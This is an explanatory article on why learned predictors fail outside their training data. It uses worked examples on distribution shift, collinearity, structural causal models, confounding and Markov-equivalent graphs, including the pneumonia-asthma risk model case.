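# Causal structure, correlation and how learned predictors extrapolate

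## What do correlation, causation and extrapolation mean for a learned predictor?

A learned predictor is a function that a computer fits to past data. It takes input features X and returns a guess of a target quantity Y, such as the price of a house from its size and district, or the chance of a disease from a patient's test results. Fitting relies on correlation, which here loosely means that knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. Causation means that changing X would change Y. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although changing the stork population would not change the birth rate.

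The number of storks can predict the number of births as long as conditions stay the same. A predictor can become unreliable when conditions differ from those behind its data, for example if a conservation programme doubles the number of storks, or a hospital applies a diagnostic model to patients older than any in its records. The hospital's case is extrapolation, which means prediction at inputs that the training data could not have contained. Many researchers think causal structure determines which learned relationships still hold when conditions change.

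### Regression and the held-out test

Regression estimates the typical value of Y for each value of X. A loss function measures the error of each prediction, often as the squared difference from the true value. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss over the population, R[f] = E[loss(f(X), Y)]. With squared loss, the function with the lowest risk is the conditional expectation E[Y | X = x], the average of Y among all cases whose features equal x.

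Nobody can compute the risk directly, because nobody has data on the whole population. The standard substitute is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which Hardt and Recht (2021) define in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. ERM averages the loss over n labelled examples and chooses the function with the lowest average from some family, such as straight lines or neural networks of a given shape. This procedure does not depend on why a feature is informative. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, describes a bird detector trained on photographs from a forest. It could use the bird's appearance, or it could use the branch that tends to run along the bottom of the frame when a bird is perching there. Both features work well in the forest, but only the bird's appearance works indoors.

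A predictor can also fit its training examples closely and do badly on new ones, so practitioners keep some labelled examples out of the fitting and score the finished predictor on them. This held-out test is a good safeguard against this specific failure. Hardt and Recht call the difference between risk and average training loss the generalisation gap, and by generalisation they mean performance on fresh examples from the same distribution. The branch detector therefore passes the test if the held-out photographs come from the same forest as the training ones.

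Cho gives a short proof that a predictor can fail badly when the distribution in use, q, differs from the training distribution, p. In the proof, the inputs stay the same and the labels of a yes/no target are reversed, so that q(y | x) = 1 − p(y | x). A predictor that is right 95% of the time under p is then right 5% of the time under q, and the better it learned p, the worse it does. Its accuracy on a held-out set from p would still be 95%. Complete reversals are hardly a practical worry, but the proof rules out any method that works against every possible q, so a claim about out-of-distribution (OOD) performance must state which changes it covers. Cho prefers to describe those changes through the process that generated the data. One could instead allow every q within a certain distance of p, but Cho objects that the choice of distance measure and radius usually has no basis in the problem.

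### Support and distribution shift

The support of the training distribution is the set of combinations of input values that it can produce. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses a formal definition in which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. Suppose a hospital's records contain patients aged 20 to 90 and doses from 0 to 100 mg, but its doctors never give more than 50 mg to anyone over 70. An 80-year-old on 80 mg is outside the support, although both the age and the dose are within their recorded ranges.

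*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) defines extrapolation as inference about a conditional function, such as E[Y | X = x], at a point x outside the support of the training distribution. The training distribution does not determine the function there, because two candidates can agree everywhere on the support, and so have the same risk, yet differ by any amount outside it. More data from the same source will never distinguish them. Choosing between them requires something beyond the data, which may be an assumed formula such as a straight line, an assumed property such as smoothness or periodicity, or knowledge of the mechanism, as when a physical law fixes the shape of the curve.

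Extrapolation is best reserved for predictions outside the support of the training distribution, though some papers use the word more loosely. *Progression* (2024) also counts test points that are merely far from the training samples. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) repeats a common observation that when data has many features, most test points fall outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. On that usage, nearly every prediction about an image is an extrapolation. But the hull depends on which examples were sampled, so new draws from the training distribution can often fall outside it. A held-out test measures performance well on those draws but gives no information about points outside the support, and only the strict sense separates the two cases.

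Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the predictor encounters in use. The joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can change. In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is nearly the same in both. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same inputs go with different targets. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any learning method, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in P(Y | X) and the only remedy is new information, such as new labelled examples.

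Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) stays fixed, but Pfister and Bühlmann point out that this secures predictions only if the new inputs stay inside the training support. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons. The labelling rule is the same for both, but the training distribution could not have produced a cartoon. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) notes that predictions can suffer even inside the support, because fitting to finite data may favour a simple function that is accurate where the training inputs were dense and poor where the new ones are.

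The distinction between the two shifts is not well defined outside the shared support. Concept shift is measured by comparing the old P(Y | X = x) with the new one at the same x. Chen and Xia show that if the old distribution cannot produce x, the old value is arbitrary, and so is any average that includes it. They instead pair each new input with nearby old ones and compare their targets. This difference can be estimated from data, but it compares different inputs.

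### Structural causal models and interventions

Probabilities alone do not show which of two variables causes the other. A structural causal model adds this information through a set of equations, one per variable, each describing how that variable arises from its direct causes and random noise. Hardt and Recht suggest thinking of the model as a computer program that generates the data line by line, and of an intervention as an edit to one of the lines.

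In an imaginary mining town, exposure to dust (C) causes a lung disease (Y), and the disease causes a cough (S), so the graph is C → Y → S. The noise term U_C is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and U_Y and U_S are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. All three are independent. In the table, := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation can't be rearranged as in ordinary algebra.

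| | As the town is | After do(S = 1): everyone inhales a powder that causes coughing | After do(C = 0): the mine closes and the dust is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | C := U_C | the same | C := 0 |
| Disease | Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.2 + 0.6·C, else 0 | the same | the same |
| Cough | S := 1 if U_S < 0.1 + 0.8·Y, else 0 | S := 1 | the same |
| Share with the disease | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Share with a cough | 50% | 100% | 26% |

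In the first column, 80% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people fall ill, and 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people cough. Each intervention replaces one equation. The powder makes everyone cough but makes nobody ill, because the equation for the disease does not include the cough. Closing the mine lowers the disease rate, which lowers the cough rate through the unchanged equation for coughing.

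The notation do(X = x) means that X is set to x rather than observed to be x. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains the difference by which units are averaged. E[Y | X = x] is the expected value of Y among the units that happen to have X = x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the expected value if someone set X to x for every unit. In the town, 45% of people are ill and cough and 5% are healthy and cough, so P(Y = 1 | S = 1) is 45/50, or 90%. With the powder, P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) is 50%, the ordinary disease rate. For exposure, the two quantities are equal, since 20% of people without exposure are ill whether they avoided the dust by luck or because the mine closed.

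Observing a variable and setting it can also lead to different predictions about a second variable when neither causes the other. In a toy model of Hardt and Recht's, exercise prevents both overweight and heart disease. Learning that someone is overweight raises the probability of heart disease from 1/6 to 1/3, because it shows that they don't exercise, but making everyone overweight leaves it at 1/6. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives a similar example, in which someone who finds a sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but can infer neither from having just switched it on.

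Besides interventions that fix a variable at a constant, Schölkopf and colleagues allow "soft" interventions, which alter an equation or its noise. They attribute every distribution shift to a change in at least one of the mechanisms that the equations describe. For example, an influenza winter in the town would be a soft intervention if it raised the share of healthy people who cough from a tenth to a half and left everything else as it was.

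Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on the features chosen for the predictor as well as on what happened in the world. For a predictor that uses exposure, the mine's closure is a pure covariate shift, because fewer people are exposed but the risks for exposed and unexposed people stay the same. For a predictor that uses only the cough, it is a concept shift, because the share of coughing people who have the disease falls from 90% to 69%, even though the disease produces coughs just as before. Similarly, in Cho's example, a COVID-19 model trained on symptoms in the winter of 2021 overestimates the probability of infection in 2024 because far fewer people have the disease.

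### The thesis and its two readings

Data determine a predictor only where there are data, which follows from the definition of support. What holds elsewhere depends on how the data were produced and on what has changed since. Causal models address this second point, which the literature often states more strongly. Schölkopf and colleagues write that learning what causes what gives knowledge that "holds beyond the support" of the data at hand. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the necessity of causal structure as a theorem, on the ground that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in a single environment (one hospital, one country, one period) minimises risk there and not the largest risk across all environments. It likens the result to the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method can succeed without prior assumptions. The shortfall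 of ERM is real, but it does not by itself show that the missing assumptions have to be causal, since smoothness and periodicity are assumptions too.

"Beyond the data" is also ambiguous. Pfister and Bühlmann use "causal extrapolation" only for the step from observed data to the effects of an intervention, and they stress that this step mostly involves input values already in the data. Predicting the disease rate after the mine closes is such a case, because the data already include the half of the town that never breathed the dust. Predicting the effect of a dose larger than any patient has received is a different task, and a correct causal graph is not enough for it.

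Under the strong reading of the thesis, a predictor should use only the direct causes of the target. Under the weaker reading, we need to know which mechanisms stay fixed, and can then use any feature, including a symptom, whose relation to the target that knowledge shows to be stable. In the town, guessing "ill" for everyone exposed is right 80% of the time, and guessing "ill" for everyone with a cough is right 90% of the time. If the mine closes, both figures stay the same, so following the strong reading lowers accuracy by ten percentage points with no benefit. In the influenza winter, the cough rule drops to 70% and the exposure rule stays at 80%. The two readings should be judged separately, because a dataset on which causes alone predict badly is evidence against the first but not necessarily the second.

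Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, draw the same contrast for skin cancer. Their two patient populations differ in skin tone, which changes how one symptom presents and may also affect a second. A model built on the causes carries over to the second population in either case. If the second symptom is unaffected, a model that includes it also carries over and could predict better. No amount of data from the first population can establish whether the second symptom is affected.

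## Why can a regression that fits its data closely fail far from them?

Predictors typically lose accuracy when people use them in a new setting, as Nastl and Hardt (2024) note at the start of *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* This can happen in at least three ways, and a close fit protects against none of them. The true curve may bend beyond the range of the data, two inputs that always moved together may stop doing so, or the relation between inputs and target may have depended on circumstances that later changed. These problems have different remedies, and not all of the remedies involve causes.

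### A curve beyond its range

Suppose that y = √x exactly, and that the training data cover x evenly from 1 to 2. The least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest average squared error, is y = 0.60 + 0.41x. Its error between 1 and 2 is at most about 0.013, and its R², the share of the variance in y that it accounts for, is 99.8%. The logarithmic curve y = 0.99 + 0.60 ln x also has an R² of 99.8% on the same data.

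| x | True value, √x | Straight line | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.72 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 41.78 | 3.76 |

The two fitted curves stay within 0.03 of each other over the whole training range, but at x = 100 they are 38 apart, and the true value lies between them.

*The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) explains that lines fit well at short range because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and the error of the straight approximation shrinks with the square of the distance. The best line therefore depends on where the inputs lie. Shalizi draws noisy data from the square-root curve over different ranges and fits a line to each. Without the noise, the best slope is 0.80 for inputs between 0 and 1, and 0.32 for inputs between 2 and 3. The line fitted to all the samples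 pooled together is a poor approximation everywhere, yet it has the highest R², 0.96.

R² can mislead even when the true relation is a straight line, because it depends on how spread out the inputs are. If y = x + noise and the noise has variance 1, the correct line has an R² of 50% when x has variance 1 and 90% when x has variance 9.

A small standard error doesn't protect against this failure either. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one sample to the next. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the square-root data and fit the line to 10,000 points, the usual 95% interval for the line's height at x = 100 is about 41.8 ± 0.3. With a million points, it is about 41.8 ± 0.03. The interval is calculated on the assumption that a line is the right shape, so it measures only uncertainty about which line fits best.

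Data can also be missing from the middle of a range. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a curve for the risk of death against heart rate to the records of pneumonia patients. The records contained no rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the database stored both normal and unmeasured rates as 0. This gap includes the normal range for a healthy adult, 60 to 100 beats per minute. Within the gap, the height of the curve depends only on how the fitting method bridges it.

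### Inputs that move together

A tomato grower records the temperature inside an unheated greenhouse (x1) and outside it (x2), and the plants' growth each day (y). All three are on scales where 0 is the average, and both temperatures have variance 1. The correlation between the temperatures is 0.99. The predictors "y = x1" and "y = x2" differ by x1 − x2, which has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so the typical (root mean square) difference between their predictions is 0.14. If growth follows the inside temperature, plus noise of variance 1, their mean squared errors are 1.00 and 1.02 respectively.

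Then the grower installs a heater. On a very cold day the inside temperature is 3 and the outside temperature is −3, and the predictions are 3 and −3, a difference of 6. Neither reading is strange by itself, since each occurs about once in 740 days if the temperatures follow a bell curve. But the difference between them is 42 times its usual size. A bell curve gives every combination some positive density, so this point is formally inside the support, but without a heater the grower would see a gap that large on fewer than one day in 10³⁹⁰.

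Statisticians call this problem collinearity. It occurs when one input is exactly or nearly a linear combination of the others. Shalizi gives an example of an exact case, a dataset that lists people's weight in both pounds and kilograms. At 2.2 pounds to the kilogram, the formulas "pounds", "2.2 × kilograms" and "1001 × pounds − 2200 × kilograms" give identical predictions for everybody, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. But if someone enters one weight a kilogram too high without changing the pounds, the last formula's prediction is off by 2,200.

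When two inputs are nearly collinear, the data contain only a little information about which one matters. If the inputs have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)), where n is the number of examples and σ² is the noise variance. After 100 days in the greenhouse, each weight has a standard error of 0.71, against 0.10 if the temperatures were uncorrelated. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of only 0.10. The grower can therefore predict growth well when both temperatures are 3 (standard error 0.3), but hardly at all when they are 3 and −3 (standard error 4.2).

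Here, unlike with the square-root curve, the standard error is large where the prediction is bad, and more data of the same kind helps, though slowly. A hundred times as many days would cut the standard error from 4.2 to 0.42. A single day with the heater on would reduce it about as much as 1,800 ordinary days, because it separates the two temperatures.

Even when a huge sample makes the standard errors small, the weights can be wrong. Winship and Western (2016) argue in *Multicollinearity and Model Misspecification* that near collinearity also magnifies small mistakes in the model. Suppose that the outside temperature has a correlation of 0.01 with something unmeasured that affects growth, such as sunlight, and that the inside temperature has none. If the two temperatures were uncorrelated, this would shift the weight on the outside temperature from 0 to 0.01. With a correlation of 0.99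 between the two temperatures, the weights move from 1 and 0 to about 0.5 and 0.5, however many days the grower records. The prediction for the bitter day becomes 0, whereas the inside temperature alone would give 3.

Shalizi lists three ways to deal with collinearity: find data in which the inputs are not collinear, drop one of the inputs, or choose among the equally good predictors by some further principle, such as a preference for small weights. Only new data can show which temperature the plants respond to. Dropping an input is a guess about which one matters, and a preference for small weights divides the weight between the two temperatures.

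### Circumstances that changed

A relation can also change because of an unmeasured variable. Shalizi simulates a target Y that is the sum of two inputs, X and Z, plus a little noise, and fits a line using X alone. When X and Z have a correlation of 0.1, the slope in a sample of 100 is 1.2, because a high X tends to come with a high Z. When the correlation is −0.1, the slope is 0.79. X and Z each have the same distribution in both cases and affect Y in the same way, so checking only the values of X would not reveal the change.

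A far more dangerous version of this problem arose in Pittsburgh in the 1990s, when researchers wanted to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated as inpatients at 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients died. The records listed 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All eight did well. Of the 30% or so of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died.

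One method was a program that learns if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general.

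The pattern in the records was real, though it looks medically absurd. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below average. They give no figures for this, and none of the 46 findings recorded treatment, so the explanation rests on what doctors knew about hospital practice.

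Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they are treated at home (both figures are invented). A model fitted to the hospital's records predicts the 5% risk, and a held-out test confirms it because those patients had intensive care too. An administrator could safely use the model to forecast next year's deaths, as long as care stays the same. But if the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is under 6%, asthma patients lose the care that kept their risk low, and their deaths rise from 50 to 250 per 1,000. The model estimates P(death | asthma) under the old practice, but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)) to decide whom to send home.

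The researchers knew that their data had this weakness. Ambrosino and colleagues state that any model learned from inpatients alone depends on the assumption that low-risk inpatients would do no worse as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues explicitly state the same assumption, which is false for asthma patients. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would give the ideal data, but the researchers rule that out as unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home.

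Adding more inpatients would not have helped, because it would have made the estimate of the 5% more precise without providing any information about the 25%. Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of 100 to 6,000 patients and found little improvement beyond about 3,000. Caruana (2017) made the point in a keynote talk with an imaginary model trained on a million patients and thousands of clinical features. Its AUC on test data, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, is 0.95. Caruana said the model would not be safe to use on real patients unless a human expert could understand and edit it first.

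The project's team judged its neural networks too risky for patients, even though on one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each finding a weight. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it. The networks had presumably learned the pattern too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues used the 14,199 records to fit a new model that lets a doctor inspect the contribution of each finding. It again rated asthma as protective. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

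Deleting the asthma column would not repair such a model, because it would then treat asthma patients like otherwise similar people, which still understates their risk at home. It could also recover part of the pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 findings, because wheezing is correlated with asthma. Caruana and colleagues also mention relabeling every asthma patient in the data as having died, but they point out that this confuses receiving care with dying. An expert can reverse the sign of the asthma weight by hand, but the records don't show how large the new weight should be.

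A different kind of data can help more. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used data on 2,287 patients from five institutions, including some treated at home. They defined a bad outcome as death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care therefore no longer counted as a success. But doctors had still chosen which patients stayed at home, presumably those they thought would cope.

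### Which of these failures are causal?

R², standard errors and held-out tests describe only the population that the data came from. A larger sample makes that description more precise but doesn't extend it to other populations. Whether causal knowledge can supply the missing information depends on why the regression fails.

The straight line's failure at x = 100 does not depend on whether x causes y. Suppose an experimenter sets x by hand, so we know that x causes y, but only tries values between 1 and 2. The line and the logarithmic curve still fit equally well and disagree by 38 at x = 100. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove that generalizing requires strong assumptions about the function whenever interventions push the inputs outside the training support.

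Collinearity is only partly a causal problem. Pounds and kilograms measure the same thing, so choosing between them isn't a causal question. In the greenhouse, knowing that plants respond to the air around them is enough reason to use the inside temperature as the predictor, and it keeps working when the heater comes on. But suppose the grower had always increased water and fertiliser together. Both affect growth, so a correct causal graph would have an arrow from each to growth, but it would not show how much each contributed. To find that out, the grower would still have to vary one without the other.

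The asthma failure is causal because adopting the model changes the equation that determines who gets intensive care, while the disease and the effect of that care stay the same. Nobody could work out the consequences of this change from the correlations between the 46 findings and death. Restricting the model to direct causes among those findings would not have prevented the mistake, because asthma is plausibly a direct cause of death from pneumonia. The missing variable is care, which asthma also influences. Adding it to the records would have helped only partly. If nearly all asthma patients went to intensive care, asthma and care are almost collinear, and an asthma patient treated at home is outside the support of any dataset that contains only inpatients.

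## How can two causal structures explain the same observations?

In the asthma case, doctors could explain the pattern because they knew how hospitals treated asthma patients. Without such knowledge, a correlation often has several causal explanations that fit the data equally well but lead to different predictions when conditions change. This can happen with only two variables.

### Three models of one correlation

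A chain of shops records its advertising spending (X) and its sales (Y) in many towns. Both variables are standard normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. At least three models could have generated these records:

- Model A (direct cause): advertising raises sales. X is standard normal, and Y := 0.9X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.19.
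- Model B (common cause): a town's prosperity (Z), which nobody recorded, raises both. Z is standard normal, X := 0.949Z + noise and Y := 0.949Z + noise, where the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 0.1.
- The reversed model: head office gives a bigger advertising budget to towns that sell more. Y is standard normal, and X := 0.9Y + noise, where the noise has variance 0.19.

All the noise is normal. In model A, the variance of Y is 0.9² + 0.19 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.9. In model B, X and Y each have variance 0.949² + 0.1 = 1. They share only Z, so their covariance is 0.949², which is again 0.9. The reversed model is model A with X and Y swapped. X and Y are jointly normal in all three models, so their means, variances and covariance determine their joint distribution, which is therefore the same in all three.

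A larger sample cannot show which model is true. Suppose a procedure takes the records of a million towns and picks model A with probability 95% when model A is true. It will also pick model A with probability 95% when model B is true, because the records have the same distribution in both cases. A held-out test cannot distinguish the models either, because the predictor y = 0.9x has a mean squared error of 0.19 under all three, and no other predictor based on X does better.

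### What happens at X = 10

For a town where X = 10, the regression predicts Y = 9. Even if the equations still hold that far out, whether 9 is a good prediction depends on the model and on how X came to be 10.

| Average of Y when X is 10, or averages 10 | Model A | Model B | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office sets X to 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Whatever normally drives X has risen | 9 | 10 | 11.1 |

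Setting X to 10 does not change the equation for Y. In model A, Y still equals 0.9X plus noise, so it averages 9. In model B, the equation for Y contains only prosperity, which still averages 0, so the extra advertising has no effect on Y. It also has no effect on Y in the reversed model.

The second row describes a boom. In model B, if average prosperity rises to about 10.5, advertising and sales both rise to an average of 10. In the reversed model, sales rise to 11.1, and advertising rises in response. In model A, the reason for the rise in advertising doesn't matter, as long as it affects sales only through advertising.

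The regression's prediction for the boom in model B is 1 too low because the regression was fitted to towns in normal times. In those towns, high advertising is due partly to prosperity, which also raises sales, and partly to chance variation that doesn't affect sales. If a town had X = 10 in normal times, which would happen in about one in 10²³ towns, prosperity would account for 9 of the 10 on average and chance for the other 1. In the boom, prosperity accounts for all 10.

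Knowing that model B is true is therefore not enough to predict sales. Advertising has no effect on sales in that model, so a forecaster might simply predict average sales. In the boom, that forecast would be wrong by 10, while the regression would be wrong by only 1. If head office sets the budget, the forecast is right and the regression is wrong by 9.

Head office could also add 10 to whatever each town would have spent. Under model B, sales then average 0, but higher spending still indicates greater prosperity, so a town that spends 11 should have sales of about 0.9. Christiansen and colleagues call this kind of change confounding-preserving, because the hidden cause still influences X in the same way. A change that makes X independent of the hidden cause, such as setting it to 10 everywhere, is confounding-removing.

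They also prove that we can't predict the results of some changes even if we know the exact effect of X on Y. In their example, a new policy sets X to a fixed multiple of the hidden cause. The data don't determine the scale of the hidden cause, so models with the same observed distribution and the same effect of X still predict different relationships between X and Y under the policy.

### Mixtures of the two explanations

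Advertising may raise sales while prosperity raises both. Suppose that prosperity supplies a share s of the variance of advertising:

X := √s · Z + √(1 − s) · E
Y := bX + cZ + noise of variance v

Here E is another standard normal variable, independent of Z, and b is the effect of advertising on sales. To match the data, the model must give X and Y a covariance of 0.9, so b + c√s = 0.9 and therefore c = (0.9 − b)/√s. It must also give Y a variance of 1, so b² + 2bc√s + c² + v = 1.

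Write d for 0.9 − b, the amount by which the regression overstates the effect. Then c√s = d, and since (b + d)² = 0.81, the first two terms of the variance, b² + 2bd, equal 0.81 − d². The third term is d²/s. The condition becomes 0.81 − d² + d²/s + v = 1, or

v = 0.19 − d²(1 − s)/s.

A variance cannot be negative, so |0.9 − b| can be at most √(0.19s/(1 − s)). Every value of b within this limit fits the data perfectly, because the formulas then give a suitable c and v.

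| Share of X's variance that comes from Z | Possible effects b | Average of Y if head office sets X to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 to 1.05 | 7.5 to 10.5 |
| 50% | 0.46 to 1.34 | 4.6 to 13.4 |
| 81% | 0 to 1.80 | 0 to 18 |
| 90% | −0.41 to 2.21 | −4.1 to 22.1 |

Model B is the case with s = 0.9 and b = 0. With the same s, advertising could also have more than twice the effect that the regression suggests, or it could put customers off.

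Advertising can have zero effect on sales only if prosperity explains at least 81% of the variance of advertising, the same share of the variance of sales that advertising explains in the regression. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett give the general rule in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for this kind of calculation. To account for the whole association, a confounder must explain at least as much of the treatment as the treatment explains of the outcome, even if the confounder explains everything left over in the outcome.

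b can reach the limits in the table only when v = 0, which means that prosperity explains all the variation in sales that advertising leaves unexplained. If prosperity explains only a tenth of that variation, the formula that Cinelli and colleagues use narrows the last range to between 0.49 and 1.31. Outside knowledge about the hidden cause can therefore rule out many values of b that more data of the same kind could not.

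Cinelli and colleagues' main example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, 1,276 of whom had been in their villages during an attack. They ask whether being injured made people more or less willing to make peace. Because the survey recorded details such as age, gender and occupation, a researcher can ask how many times stronger than gender, for example, a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. How far the result can be trusted then depends on how good the researcher's reasons are for thinking that no hidden cause is that strong.

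A strong hidden cause does not always bias the estimate. In an extreme example from *Long Story Short* (2021), a hidden variable U explains all the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome, but the treatment varies with U and the outcome with U². The estimate has no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated in this example.

Models with the same causal graph can also fit the same observations but differ in the size of an effect. Christiansen (2020), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Hidden Variables*, constructs three linear models, each with two hidden and two recorded variables. All three have the same causal graph and the same distribution of the recorded variables. The effect of one recorded variable on the other is 1 in the true model, and 4/3 and 0 in the alternatives. A regression would give 4/3, which is correct only in the model where hidden causes do not contribute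 to the correlation.

### Which graphs fit the same data?

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a general principle linking correlation and causation. It holds that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause, and that the correlation disappears once we know whether that cause occurred (*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020).

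Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 80% on those nights and 10% on others. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. On nights with tainted food, both are ill 64% of the time, which is 80% of 80%, so their illnesses are uncorrelated on those nights.

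The principle has disputed exceptions. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, apparently without a common cause. A standard reply is that yearly readings of a rising quantity are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so their correlation is weak evidence about any underlying probabilities. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply might also exclude the troupe example, since someone who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Quantum physics provides a harder case, because measurements on distant particles show correlations that common causes cannot explain if those causes act only locally and are independent of the experimenters' choices.

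In another respect, Reichenbach's principle is too easy to satisfy. For any correlation in ordinary probability theory, one can add a hidden variable that meets his conditions, as model B does for the shops. So a correlation alone can never rule out a common cause.

Recording the suspected common cause helps, but only up to a point. If the chain had data on prosperity and model B were true, advertising and sales would be uncorrelated among equally prosperous towns. This would be good evidence against a direct effect of advertising on sales. But the data would fit three graphs equally well:

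- X ← Z → Y: prosperity raises both.
- X → Z → Y: advertising somehow makes a town prosperous, which raises sales.
- X ← Z ← Y: sales make the town prosperous, which raises advertising.

If head office sets X to 10, sales average 9 under the second graph and 0 under the others, the same disagreement as before.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, explain why such graphs fit the same data. The probability of any pair of values for X and Z is P(X) · P(Z | X), which equals P(Z) · P(X | Z). We can compute either pair of factors from the other, so reversing the arrow changes only how we describe the distribution. The mining town's records would likewise look the same if the disease came first and ill people then moved to the dusty streets near the mine, perhaps for the low rents. In that case, closing the mine would leave the disease rate at 50% instead of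 lowering it to 20%.

A fourth graph, X → Z ← Y, does not fit. Here Z is a collider, a common effect of X and Y. Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and these happen independently on 10% and 20% of mornings. The car fails on 28% of mornings, and on 71% of those the tank is empty. If the driver then finds that the battery is flat, the probability of an empty tank drops back to 20%. If the battery is fine, the tank must be empty. The two causes are independent overall but dependent once we know their effect. The other three graphs imply independence once we know the middle variable, so they cannot produce this pattern.

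Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) also credits the result to Frydenberg. The graphs X → Y and X ← Y are equivalent because both link X and Y and neither has a collider. Reichenbach hoped to define the direction of causation through common causes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he should have looked to colliders, because they have a distinctive statistical signature.

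Inferring a graph from independences also requires assuming faithfulness, meaning that no independence arises because effects happen to cancel. In the mixed model for the shops, if b = 0.5 and c√s = −0.5, advertising and sales are uncorrelated even though advertising raises sales. Verma and Pearl acknowledge that such cancellations are always possible, but cite a proof by Spirtes and colleagues that they have probability zero if nothing tunes the effects' strengths.

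Hidden variables are a more practical problem. Christiansen gives an example with four variables and four arrows. If all four variables are recorded, the independences among them show the direction of the two arrows that point into a collider, but if one of the collider's two causes is hidden, the remaining independences don't show the direction of any arrow.

### What breaks the tie?

Experiments are the most direct way to tell the models apart. If the chain sets advertising at random, neither prosperity nor sales can influence it, so any remaining correlation must come from advertising's effect on sales. Suppose the chain sets X to 1 in ten randomly chosen towns and to −1 in another ten. The average difference in sales between the groups is 1.8 under model A and 0 under model B, where the standard error is 0.45. Twenty towns are therefore enough to distinguish A from B, which even a million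 passive records could not do. To separate model B from the reversed model, the chain would have to change sales instead, perhaps with vouchers, and see whether advertising changed too.

An experiment still depends on the assumptions that the assignment affects sales only through advertising and that advertising in one town doesn't draw customers from another. As with the square-root curve, the result applies only to the values tested.

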